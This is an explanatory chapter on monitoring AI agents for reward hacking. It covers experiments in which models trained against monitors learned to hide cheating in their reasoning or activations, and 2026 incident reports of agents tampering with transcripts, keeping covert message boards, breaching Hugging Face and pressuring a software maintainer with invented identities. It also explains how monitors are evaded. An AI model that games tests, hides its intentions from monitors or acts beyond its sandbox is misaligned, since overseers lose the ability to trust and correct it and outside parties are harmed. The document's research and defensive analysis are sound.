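Good conduct during an inspection is informative only if the agent couldn't tell that run from the others. Suppose an agent cheats in 1 percent of games when it sees a notice of monitoring and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If the designer puts the notice only in the sixth of games that he inspects, his records will show a cheating rate of 1 percent. The true rate across all games is

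(1 × 1% + 5 × 20%) / 6 = 16.8%.

If he inspects the same number of games at random but shows no notice in any of them, he will record a rate of about 20 percent, which is accurate. If he shows the notice in every game but still inspects only a random sixth, much as in the panopticon, both the recorded rate and the true rate will be about 1 percent for as long as the agent keeps responding to the notice.

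The designer also needs a way to notice if the effect wears off. Zou used satellite measurements of the air from every day, including days when the official monitors were off. An agent's designer can get similar data by planting a loophole, because the software records each use of it even in runs that nobody inspects. If the recorded uses rise in the runs that the monitor skips but not in those it examines, the agent has found a way to tell them apart.

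## Training experiments: rewarding agents on a monitor's verdict

Inspections and warnings do not change the agent. A designer with a working monitor may also want to use its verdicts in training, so that the agent learns not to cheat. In reinforcement learning, this only requires adding one term to the reward, a penalty subtracted from the score whenever the monitor flags the run.

When an agent's reward depends on a monitor's verdict, the monitor is part of the implemented game. Cheating that the monitor misses still earns the full score, so each of the monitor's blind spots is a new loophole.

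In a common form of this training, the agent writes several answers to the same problem, and the software makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a programming task gives 3 points for passing the tests and another 0.5 for code that runs, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 3 points. An honest solution earns 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5. A cheat that passes the tests earns 0.5 if the monitor flags it and 3.5 if the monitor misses it. Training therefore reinforces the missed cheat as much as the honest solution, even if the agent doesn't know that a monitor exists.

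### Reading the reasoning text, then penalising it

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first used a monitor only to watch a model in training, then trained a different model with the monitor's verdict as part of its reward.

The monitored model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, had to add features to software projects until all the tests passed. During training it found two exploits that worked on almost every task, one that ended the program before all the tests had run and one that skipped tests. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they could check how many instances the monitor had caught. The monitor was GPT-4o, which was much weaker at programming than the model it monitored.

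| What the monitor saw | Ending the program early | Skipping tests | Both exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| The same, plus reasoning text | 93% | 97% | 95% |

If the gain from an exploit is 1 and the penalty for getting caught is 4, a monitor that detects 60 percent of exploits has to examine a third of runs to deter them, and one that detects 95 percent has to examine about a fifth. The monitor also found rarer exploits that worked only on particular problems, and the researchers used its flags to repair the tasks while training continued. However, it had been instructed to look for skipped tests, and the detection rates cover only two exploits that the researchers already knew about.

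A weaker model could do this because the reasoning text was easier to understand than the code. Baker and colleagues argue that the reasoning text helps to produce the model's actions. For example, a model that writes that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests is then more likely to skip them. Training therefore has some tendency to preserve readable reasoning as long as it helps the model earn reward. The argument is weaker for exploits so simple that the model can carry them out without written reasoning.

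In the second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. The model was able to edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this, and a run counted as cheating if the program passed the edited tests but failed the originals. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the model's reasoning. When the researchers left the monitor's verdict out of the reward, the model cheated more and more as training went on, but wrote about it openly. By halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly every case.

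In the next experiment, an agent received the reward only if its program passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag. This agent cheated less and produced more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell to nearly zero. The agent's reasoning text described sensible-sounding work and did not mention the cheating that followed.

Training an agent on the monitor's verdict can leave the overseer worse off even when it reduces cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 600 of 1,000 runs and the monitor flags 590 of them. After training, the agent cheats in 300 of 1,000 runs and the monitor flags three. The number of cheats has halved, but undetected cheats have risen from 10 to 297. A designer who sees only the flags would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

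A designer can also use the monitor without training the agent on its verdicts, by discarding flagged solutions and asking the agent to try again. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 tries. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. From about a quarter of the way through, a growing share of the penalised agent's accepted solutions were cheats, while the share for the unpenalised agent stayed low. But halfway through training, the unpenalised agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries.

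The researchers could see when penalising stopped helping because their software recorded the cheats. On most real tasks, a designer has no such record and wouldn't know when to stop penalising. The experiment also made evasion easy, because the monitor never saw the agent's actions. A monitor that also read the actions would at least have seen the edited tests.

### Monitors that err at random

Later researchers have trained models against monitors that do have access to the output. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what keeps such a monitor effective. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments where it found a loophole without any prompting. The model wrote no reasoning text, so every monitor had to rely on the model's answer or internal state. They ran each experiment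 ten times with the training data in different orders.

| Task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a programming problem | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that runs | The answer can replace the tests |
| Answer a patient's question | 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for being wrong but agreeing with the patient | Agree with whatever the patient suggests |
| Write a short biography | Points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double | Invent details |

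Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The other was a larger language model that rated each answer for signs of reward hacking. The researchers aimed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each monitor, but the probe's actual rate on the programming task was 9.6 percent.

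When either monitor was used to penalise answers to the programming problems, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems honestly than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the answers' true labels. The simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

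The likely reason is that a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern. If it tends to miss one kind of cheat, that kind earns more reward than the others, so training makes it more common and the detection rate falls. A monitor that errs at random misses every kind equally often, so the agent can't avoid detection more often by changing how it cheats.

Wong and colleagues also compare the average reward for cheating and for honest work. When cheating broke out, the model could solve about 35 percent of the problems. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, and a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time takes back 3 points in nine cases out of ten:

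3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that runs, 3 more points in 35 percent of cases, and loses 3 points to a false alarm one time in ten:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore earns more reward. Repeating the calculation for the other monitors, using the rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training, complicates the comparison.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Reward for cheating | Reward for an honest attempt |
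|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge was almost as accurate as the better simulated monitor, but its mistakes were mainly missed cheats, so cheating earned slightly more reward than honest work even before the model learned to evade detection. With the probe, cheating earned much more. Part of the real monitors' poor results therefore comes from low detection rates. The simulated monitor with 70 percent accuracy is a better test of the explanation about random errors. Based on its error rates, it should give the model a much stronger reason to cheat than the judge does, yet it did at least as well.

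The researchers also directly observed models evading the monitors. Models trained against the probe first shifted towards cheats that the probe had been bad at recognising from the start. Later, when cheating was already common, their activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to similar answers. Such a change might also make other tools that read activations fail, although the change was mostly confined to the part of the network that the probe read. Models trained against the judge increasingly added material that made their cheats look legitimate.

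In the three runs where Wong and colleagues checked this most closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. When they gave the same answers to three other judges that were not used in the training, those judges' accuracy fell by 30 to 34 percent. Answers that fool one judge seem to fool others too, possibly because the judges share weaknesses.

Four judges looked similar in tests before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with the best judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for models trained with the original judge. Letting the judge reason before giving its rating helped one judge but made another worse.

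### How heavy the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty for a flag from half to twice the reward for a correct solution. On the programming task, the penalty determines how the reward for a caught cheat compares with the 0.5 earned by an unflagged honest failure.

| Penalty for a flag | Caught cheat | Missed cheat | Honest failure, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
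| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

With the smallest penalty, an agent that cheats and gets caught still receives four times the reward of one that tries honestly and fails. Light penalties did nothing to prevent cheating in the experiments, and the model had no need to evade the monitor because it could accept the penalties.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, found the same threshold with a different monitor. They trained Qwen3-8B to write programs and revise them after seeing the test results. A program that passed the visible tests earned 1 point, minus a penalty of up to λ that depended on how suspicious the run looked to the monitor. With no penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the programs that passed were cheats. With λ at 2 or 10, the share fell to 1 to 5 percent. At λ = 1, a caught cheat earns at least as much as an honest failure, which earns zero, and about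 30 percent of the passing programs were still cheats after the standard length of training. At λ = 0.5, the share was 81 percent, so the penalty had hardly any effect.

Solutions produced without cheating were not always correct. With the heavier penalties, 27 to 32 percent of attempts passed the visible tests without cheating, but only about 16 or 17 percent also passed hidden tests. The instructions had told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In an early trial with tests that the agent could not edit, a milder version of the instructions produced no cheating in 160 runs. The experiment therefore shows how well a penalty suppresses cheating that the designer encouraged, which may be easier or harder to remove than cheating that develops without encouragement.

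Heavier penalties have a drawback that the table above doesn't show. As the penalty makes up more of the reward, reducing it becomes a better way to earn points than solving the problem. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, runs in which the monitor contributed more to the reward had less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but also somewhat larger changes in the activations that the probe read (a weak correlation of −0.24).

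With the largest penalty, which scaled with the probe's suspicion score, the model stopped attempting the task in 40 percent of runs and gave useless answers. Almost every real attempt received some penalty, and a useless answer that the monitor rated harmless earned more reward than an honest attempt that failed.

Jiang and colleagues report no such evasion of their main monitor, even with λ at 10. This monitor read the agent's internal states and very reliably ranked cheating runs above honest ones. But the agent had far fewer chances to find a weakness, so the monitor might still fail over more runs. Jiang and colleagues' main experiments ran for 120 steps with eight runs each, or 960 in total, while Wong and colleagues' model produced 256 answers at each of 400 steps, about 102,000 in all.

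One of Jiang and colleagues' other monitors, which judged programs by the words they contained, did fail. Among the agent's own passing programs, its chance of rating a cheat as more suspicious than an honest program started at 96 percent. By step 240 this had fallen to 14 percent, so it usually rated the honest program as more suspicious, and cheats again made up 46 percent of the passing programs in training. A monitor based on internal states, which the researchers had kept out of this training run, still flagged 96 percent of those cheats.

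### Cheats that fail

Instead of penalizing flagged answers, a designer can drop them from training, so that the model learns nothing from them. Wong and colleagues call this screening. Screening with the probe kept the model's activations from changing in any way that would have helped it evade the probe, because the model never received a lower reward for a flagged answer. But the model still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start, and screening with the judge brought no benefit.

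Screening failed in four out of ten runs even with perfect labels. The labels marked an answer as reward hacking only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version, and failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, or replaced them so badly that they failed anyway, stayed in the training data. The model could therefore keep learning to replace tests from the correct answers that did so.

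In the word game, a designer might similarly label a run as cheating only if the agent opened the answer file and then won. If the agent opened the file but misread the word and lost, the run would count as honest play.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They collected 173,561 programming runs and gave each one two labels. The first recorded whether the agent tried a shortcut, such as changing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. The second recorded whether the shortcut also worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

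When the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained to recognise successful cheats were good at that but poor at recognising attempts to cheat. The chance that a monitor rated an attempt as more suspicious than an honest run on the same problem ranged from 13 to 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. Monitors trained on attempts scored between 96 and 99.8 percent.

A result below 50 percent means that the monitor had learned to treat failed cheating as a sign of honesty. This happened because only 294 of about 11,000 attempts to cheat had succeeded in the part of the training data with editable tests. For a monitor trained on successes, the other 97 percent were labelled as negative examples. The gap was smaller when the tests couldn't be edited, because most attempts there succeeded.

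Attempts to cheat are harder to label when the designer doesn't know what they look like. Hidden tests can expose a successful cheat whatever method the agent used, as the altered tests in ImpossibleBench do, but a labeller has to recognise a failed attempt. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label most runs, with a list of categories such as test tampering and special-casing. An attempt to exploit an unanticipated loophole might fit none of them.

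### Which redesigns worked

Wong and colleagues reduced reward hacking without a monitor by replacing the hardest programming problems with easier ones. This raised the share of problems the model could solve at the start of training from 20 to 49 percent. The share of runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100 to 60 percent, and where hacking still occurred, it started about 70 steps later on average. The expected rewards help explain this. With the 90 percent monitor, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average if the model solves 20 percent of the problems, exactly as much as cheating, and 1.67 if it solves 49 percent.

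They then combined several changes for the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged more, and they used easier problems and a more capable judge. When the monitor was a probe, they also switched from penalties to screening.

On the medical questions, the original probe had not reduced the hacking rate. The redesigned probe lowered it by 22 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, while medical performance fell by about one point. The redesigned judge reduced hacking equally well without lowering medical performance. On the biographies, the redesigned judge lowered the hacking rate by 86 points and the redesigned probe by only 9. The probe had detected 68 percent of the invented biographies in a test before training, but only about 30 percent of those that appeared during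 training.

Less hacking did not always produce the result the designer wanted. With the best judge, a check against Wikipedia found support for 32 percent of the claims in the biographies, up from 11 percent in the unmonitored runs but below the 49 percent for a model trained without the loophole.

The redesigned monitors would raise too many false alarms for ordinary monitoring. In a test, the medical probe flagged 75 percent of cheating answers but also 48 percent of honest ones. Having a person review every flag would cost too much. In training, nobody reviews the flags, and a false alarm only wastes an answer that took the model a few seconds to write. A developer may therefore need one monitor for training and another for deployment.

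It's unclear how far these results extend, because Wong and colleagues used one small model and loopholes they could recognise with certainty. They warn that the loopholes in a developer's real training tasks will be more varied and harder to identify. A larger model might also evade monitors in subtler ways.

### An auditor that also learns

A fixed monitor doesn't adapt as the agent learns. One alternative is to train the monitor at the same time, but then the monitor needs a reward too. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a game between a solver, which does the task, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the solver's work.

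The solver gains Ω from misbehaving, and a failed audit lowers its reward by D. The auditor earns K for catching misbehaviour, pays c for each audit, and pays a further f for a false alarm. At the only equilibrium, the solver behaves well with probability

(K − c) / (K + f)

and the auditor checks with probability Ω / D.

As in the inspection game, the solver's penalty does not appear in the first formula. With K = 1, c = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the solver behaves well 75 percent of the time. If Ω is 1 and D is 5, the auditor checks one answer in five. Doubling D to 10 halves the auditing rate but doesn't change how often the solver behaves well. A heavier penalty makes the solver more cautious at first, so the auditor finds less misconduct, learns that checking isn't worthwhile, and checks less often.

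Agarwal and colleagues also point out that agents in training may not settle at the equilibrium, because they change only gradually. A designer could therefore adjust both sides' rewards throughout training so that the solver keeps behaving well without constant audits. In their experiment, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model played the solver and the auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test that it expected the program to fail. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well earlier choices had worked.

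Over 80 rounds, the share of problems for which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. With fixed rewards, it stayed at around 60 percent. The solver was wrong on 57 percent of 400 new problems from another collection, compared with 84 percent for a version trained with a simple fixed reward.

Much of this improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On the new problems, it gave fewer correct programs than the version with the fixed reward, and its overall result, scored with the values the researchers had chosen, was worse than the untrained model's. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The experiment also measured wrong programs, not the use of loopholes. A solver that declines when it is unsure is more honest, but the experiment didn't test whether it would avoid using an answer file it could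 open.

### The price of legibility

Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning text out of the reward and using it only for monitoring. They call what a developer gives up by doing this a monitorability tax. In their experiment, the penalised agent solved more problems honestly early in training, and the designer would have to give up that gain. A developer might also have to keep the text long, although shorter text takes less compute to produce, or avoid more efficient designs that do more of the reasoning inside the network. They don't estimate the total size of the tax.

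Developers can achieve some goals without training the model's reasoning text. For example, a company may not want to show users reasoning that contains dangerous instructions or offensive language. Training the model to write more acceptable reasoning might also teach it to leave out its intentions. Baker and colleagues suggest having a second model write a summary for users instead, so that the original text can stay unrestricted.

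Keeping the reasoning text out of the reward may not fully protect its legibility. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one can affect the other. Wong and colleagues cite later work by Drori and colleagues indicating that penalties from a monitor that sees only the output can also obscure the reasoning. The developer would then incur the tax and still lose some of the legibility it was meant to preserve.

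Another approach is to train models to write output that is easy to check. In a prover-verifier game, a prover writes a solution and a weaker verifier tries to tell whether it is correct. The prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. OpenAI researchers applied this idea to language models in 2024, using school mathematics problems. Training one model to be both correct and checkable can make it less accurate than training it only to be correct, a difference researchers call a legibility tax.

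*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two goals. One model solves the problem and then stays fixed, while a second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it. Legibility improved in the experiments without lowering accuracy, but the improvement was judged only qualitatively, with no study of human readers. The paper also suggests that part of the original legibility tax may have come from making the provers write their solutions without reasoning first.

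A translator is better suited to mathematics than to an agent's trace, because a reader can check a translated proof without the original. But a clear account of a word game can leave out the second copy of the game and still look complete. An overseer who relied on the translation would therefore need a way to check it against the raw log, as with the ledgers that summarise runs.

### Training on a monitor or measuring with it

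The strongest reason to train on a monitor's verdict is that it can reduce cheating. Jiang and colleagues removed nearly all the cheating from their agent, and Wong and colleagues' best designs removed most of it on two tasks. Even in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the penalised agent cheated less than the unpenalised one. A designer who does not train on the verdict is left with an agent that cheats openly, and must block its exploits one by one or repair the tasks.

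A designer who trains an agent on a monitor's verdict can no longer infer much from a lack of flags. A lower flag rate could mean that the agent cheats less, that it has learned to evade the monitor, or that it has learned to avoid false alarms. Wong and colleagues saw the last of these in a run where a very sensitive probe flagged about 60 percent of answers at the start. The model never started cheating, but its activations shifted until the probe hardly flagged anything. Someone who saw only the flags could not have distinguished this run from one in which the model had learned to hide its cheating.

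Designers can do some of both by training on one monitor and measuring with another. Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute, summarising the institute's 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. According to the report, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, the held-back sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training.

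A second monitor is a more independent check when it reads something different from the monitor used in training. Jiang and colleagues' agent learned to evade a monitor that looked at words, but one that read internal states still caught 96 percent of the cheats. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade one judge, three other language-model judges reading the same answers also lost much of their accuracy. A second language-model judge therefore adds little independence, as Deshpande and colleagues also found in their tests. If an agent writes out its reasoning, the designer could train it on a monitor that sees only actions and keep a monitor that reads the reasoning as the independent check, although Drori and colleagues' work suggests that the two may not be entirely separate.

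The opposite strategy is to train models to be honest about what they have done, or to be better monitors. According to Taylor, many of the experts thought this could become a central part of oversight if reasoning text becomes less informative. They disagreed about whether the honesty would carry over from training to real use, since a model could learn to appear honest only where training rewards it.

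Leaving a monitor out of the reward isn't quite enough to keep it independent. Baker and colleagues warn that repairing only the loopholes a monitor flags favors the ones it misses. Discarding whole training runs has a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of training runs produce an agent that cheats visibly, 5 percent an honest agent, and 5 percent an agent whose cheating the held-out monitor can't see. A developer who retrains until the monitor flags nothing will end up with a hidden cheater half the time, compared with one time in 20 without this selection, even though the monitor's verdict never entered the reward.

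Developers can also test an agent with a planted loophole, but they must not use the result to set the reward or to choose between training runs. The test shows only whether the agent uses that kind of loophole.

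## Laboratory records and incident reports

Training runs and evaluations at AI companies also contain loopholes that nobody planted. In 2026, several developers and evaluators published accounts of agents that exploited them, sometimes by attacking other people's computers. Most of these accounts come from the organisations that were running the agents. They show how monitors and their operators handled unexpected behaviour.

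### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests how well AI agents can hack. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it broke in. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counts as failure. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have separated it from the internet and the other agents. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, and others used a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

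Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of these agents left messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its production systems.

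Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model in the company's own tests. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they held back from using this method because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't built that check, so, as Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the calculated flags.

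This is the closest real case to Bentham's empty lodge. The agents acted as though an inspector would read everything they did, although there was no inspector, and they still didn't play the game they were given. Hundreds of them spent days trying to make a forbidden route look legitimate. They tried to replace the target program with an easier one, alter their own transcripts and interfere with the grading.

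As the deterrence condition predicts, a failing score was no threat to agents with impossible tasks. The agents used this reasoning on one another. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already contained the calculated flag, since they expected the scorer to fail it. Some agents recruited others for experiments that could ruin a participant's own run, and one recruiter argued that a poisoned agent had no score left to lose.

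The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. OpenAI describes the same conduct as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. The difference matters because a monitor that looked only for agents downloading answers could have missed much of the activity.

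If the agents hadn't expected an inspector, many would probably have submitted the calculated flags and stopped. OpenAI would then have seen some surprisingly high scores, but perhaps no security alert.

### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity several times before they stopped it.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
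| 12 May | Posted the first message on the package server, during a training run | No recorded response |
| About 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network, which set off a security alert | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run needn't stop |
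| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, which set off another alert | Staff found that agents had administrator-level control, and took the server offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards on the rebuilt server | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access |
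| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Set off an alert about unusual account activity | Staff began to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and stopped the evaluation |

Eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the end of the evaluation. OpenAI made the connection only after it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack.

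The monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff correctly identified the evaluation and the message board, but this did not stop the agents. Staff repaired the server on 5 July, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

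All three alerts came from tools that monitor networks, servers and accounts. These tools respond when an agent scans a network or crashes a server, whether or not the agent is playing the designed game. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning text, but it had used them mainly on its internal coding agents and not on research runs like these.

OpenAI states that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its methods for finding such behaviour after it knew about the attack, and it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Catching a known case is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new one. An alert would have helped only if the staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June.

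### Investigating 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. This was too much for them to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, even though they already knew which runs to look at.

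The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

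The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. A monitor from the same model family as the agents it checks might share their blind spots, and this one might also have had some tendency to cooperate with them.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All of these alterations were small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different runs or logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

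The agents' reasoning text was much more informative. At least a fifth of the agents clearly expressed interest in altering their transcripts, and in every case the investigators examined, the agents said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer. They showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. One explanation Wijk and colleagues offer is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning text, as Baker and colleagues recommend. The messages the agents sent one another were much harder to read. Many were long strings of capital letters and abbreviations that the investigators could hardly understand without context, although other agents seemed to understand them at once.

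OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment and say that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. But the period did not include the message boards used during training, and the agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of either.

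### A message board in public view

Other OpenAI agents had to look up information on the web, which OpenAI meant them to read but not write to. They found a way to post on a little-used German wiki for programmers, where they asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions.

The outside researchers who discovered the agents' activity on the wiki counted 18,000 posts, according to a quotation in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Two of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, told Reuters that they had found more than 15,000 edits, though the two figures may count different things. The technology website tbreak, summarising the researchers' report, says the agents first succeeded in editing the wiki on 24 May and became much more active in June. Fortune (2026) reports that they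 used it for about two months.

The activity fell steeply a day after OpenAI learned of it, but the company didn't tell the public. Von Arx and Byrd found the posts in late August, about three months after the first successful edit, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, citing Reuters' sources, reports that OpenAI had known for weeks. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in the report on that attack. OpenAI later acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident" and said it was working on rules for when to disclose such cases.

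The wiki accidentally made the agents' activity public, but for three months apparently nobody outside OpenAI recognised what they were seeing. After the story came out, people knew what to look for, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. The number of known cases therefore rose partly because more people were searching.

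### A warning that agents could test

The same issue of *Import AI* describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. An automatic grader checked their proofs. Their instructions required genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to get around the grader would be detected and receive no credit. Proofs that the grader accepted went into a library that all the agents could read.

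The agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. Others saw its accepted proofs in the library, and over the next 27 minutes the group used the flaw to get credit for the remaining 34 problems. The score was perfect, although only 52 percent of the problems had genuine solutions.

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit without hesitation | 9% |
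| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused to use it and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

In the earlier experiments on being watched, a language model usually could not check whether a warning was true. Here the agents could see that other agents' false proofs passed, so they could learn how loose the inspection was without taking any risk themselves. Some concluded that the warning was a bluff.

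Competition also made cheating more attractive. A solved problem left the pool, so an honest agent could work on a proof for a long time and then lose the problem to an agent that cheated. This lowers what an agent can expect from honest play and so raises g, its gain from the exploit in the deterrence condition. The agents could also see that the chance of getting caught was close to zero.

The agents who refused to cheat greatly outnumbered those who cheated, and several of those who refused described how to repair the grader. Other agents could not dispute a false proof or remove it from the library. They could send reports to the organisers, but nobody read them while the experiment ran. If somebody had read them as they arrived, the organisers might have stopped the cheating within minutes.

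These whistleblowers are more encouraging than the models in Golchin and Wetter's study, which reported few of their own violations. But reporting another agent is a different choice from reporting oneself, and an agent whose problems were disappearing also had a reason to complain. The percentages come from a single run with one model, described by DeepMind's own researchers and summarised by Clark, so they may not hold for other groups of agents.

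### Unsanctioned actions in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated computer network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools. It didn't tell them to leave real people and organisations alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

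In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged its contribution, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

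The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert led staff to the malicious code in one run, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automatic scans and expert reading, and found the other nine affected runs.

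| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent, but these figures are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the test. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because agents also left the test in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hasn't established to what extent the agents believed the people they targeted were part of a fictional scenario.

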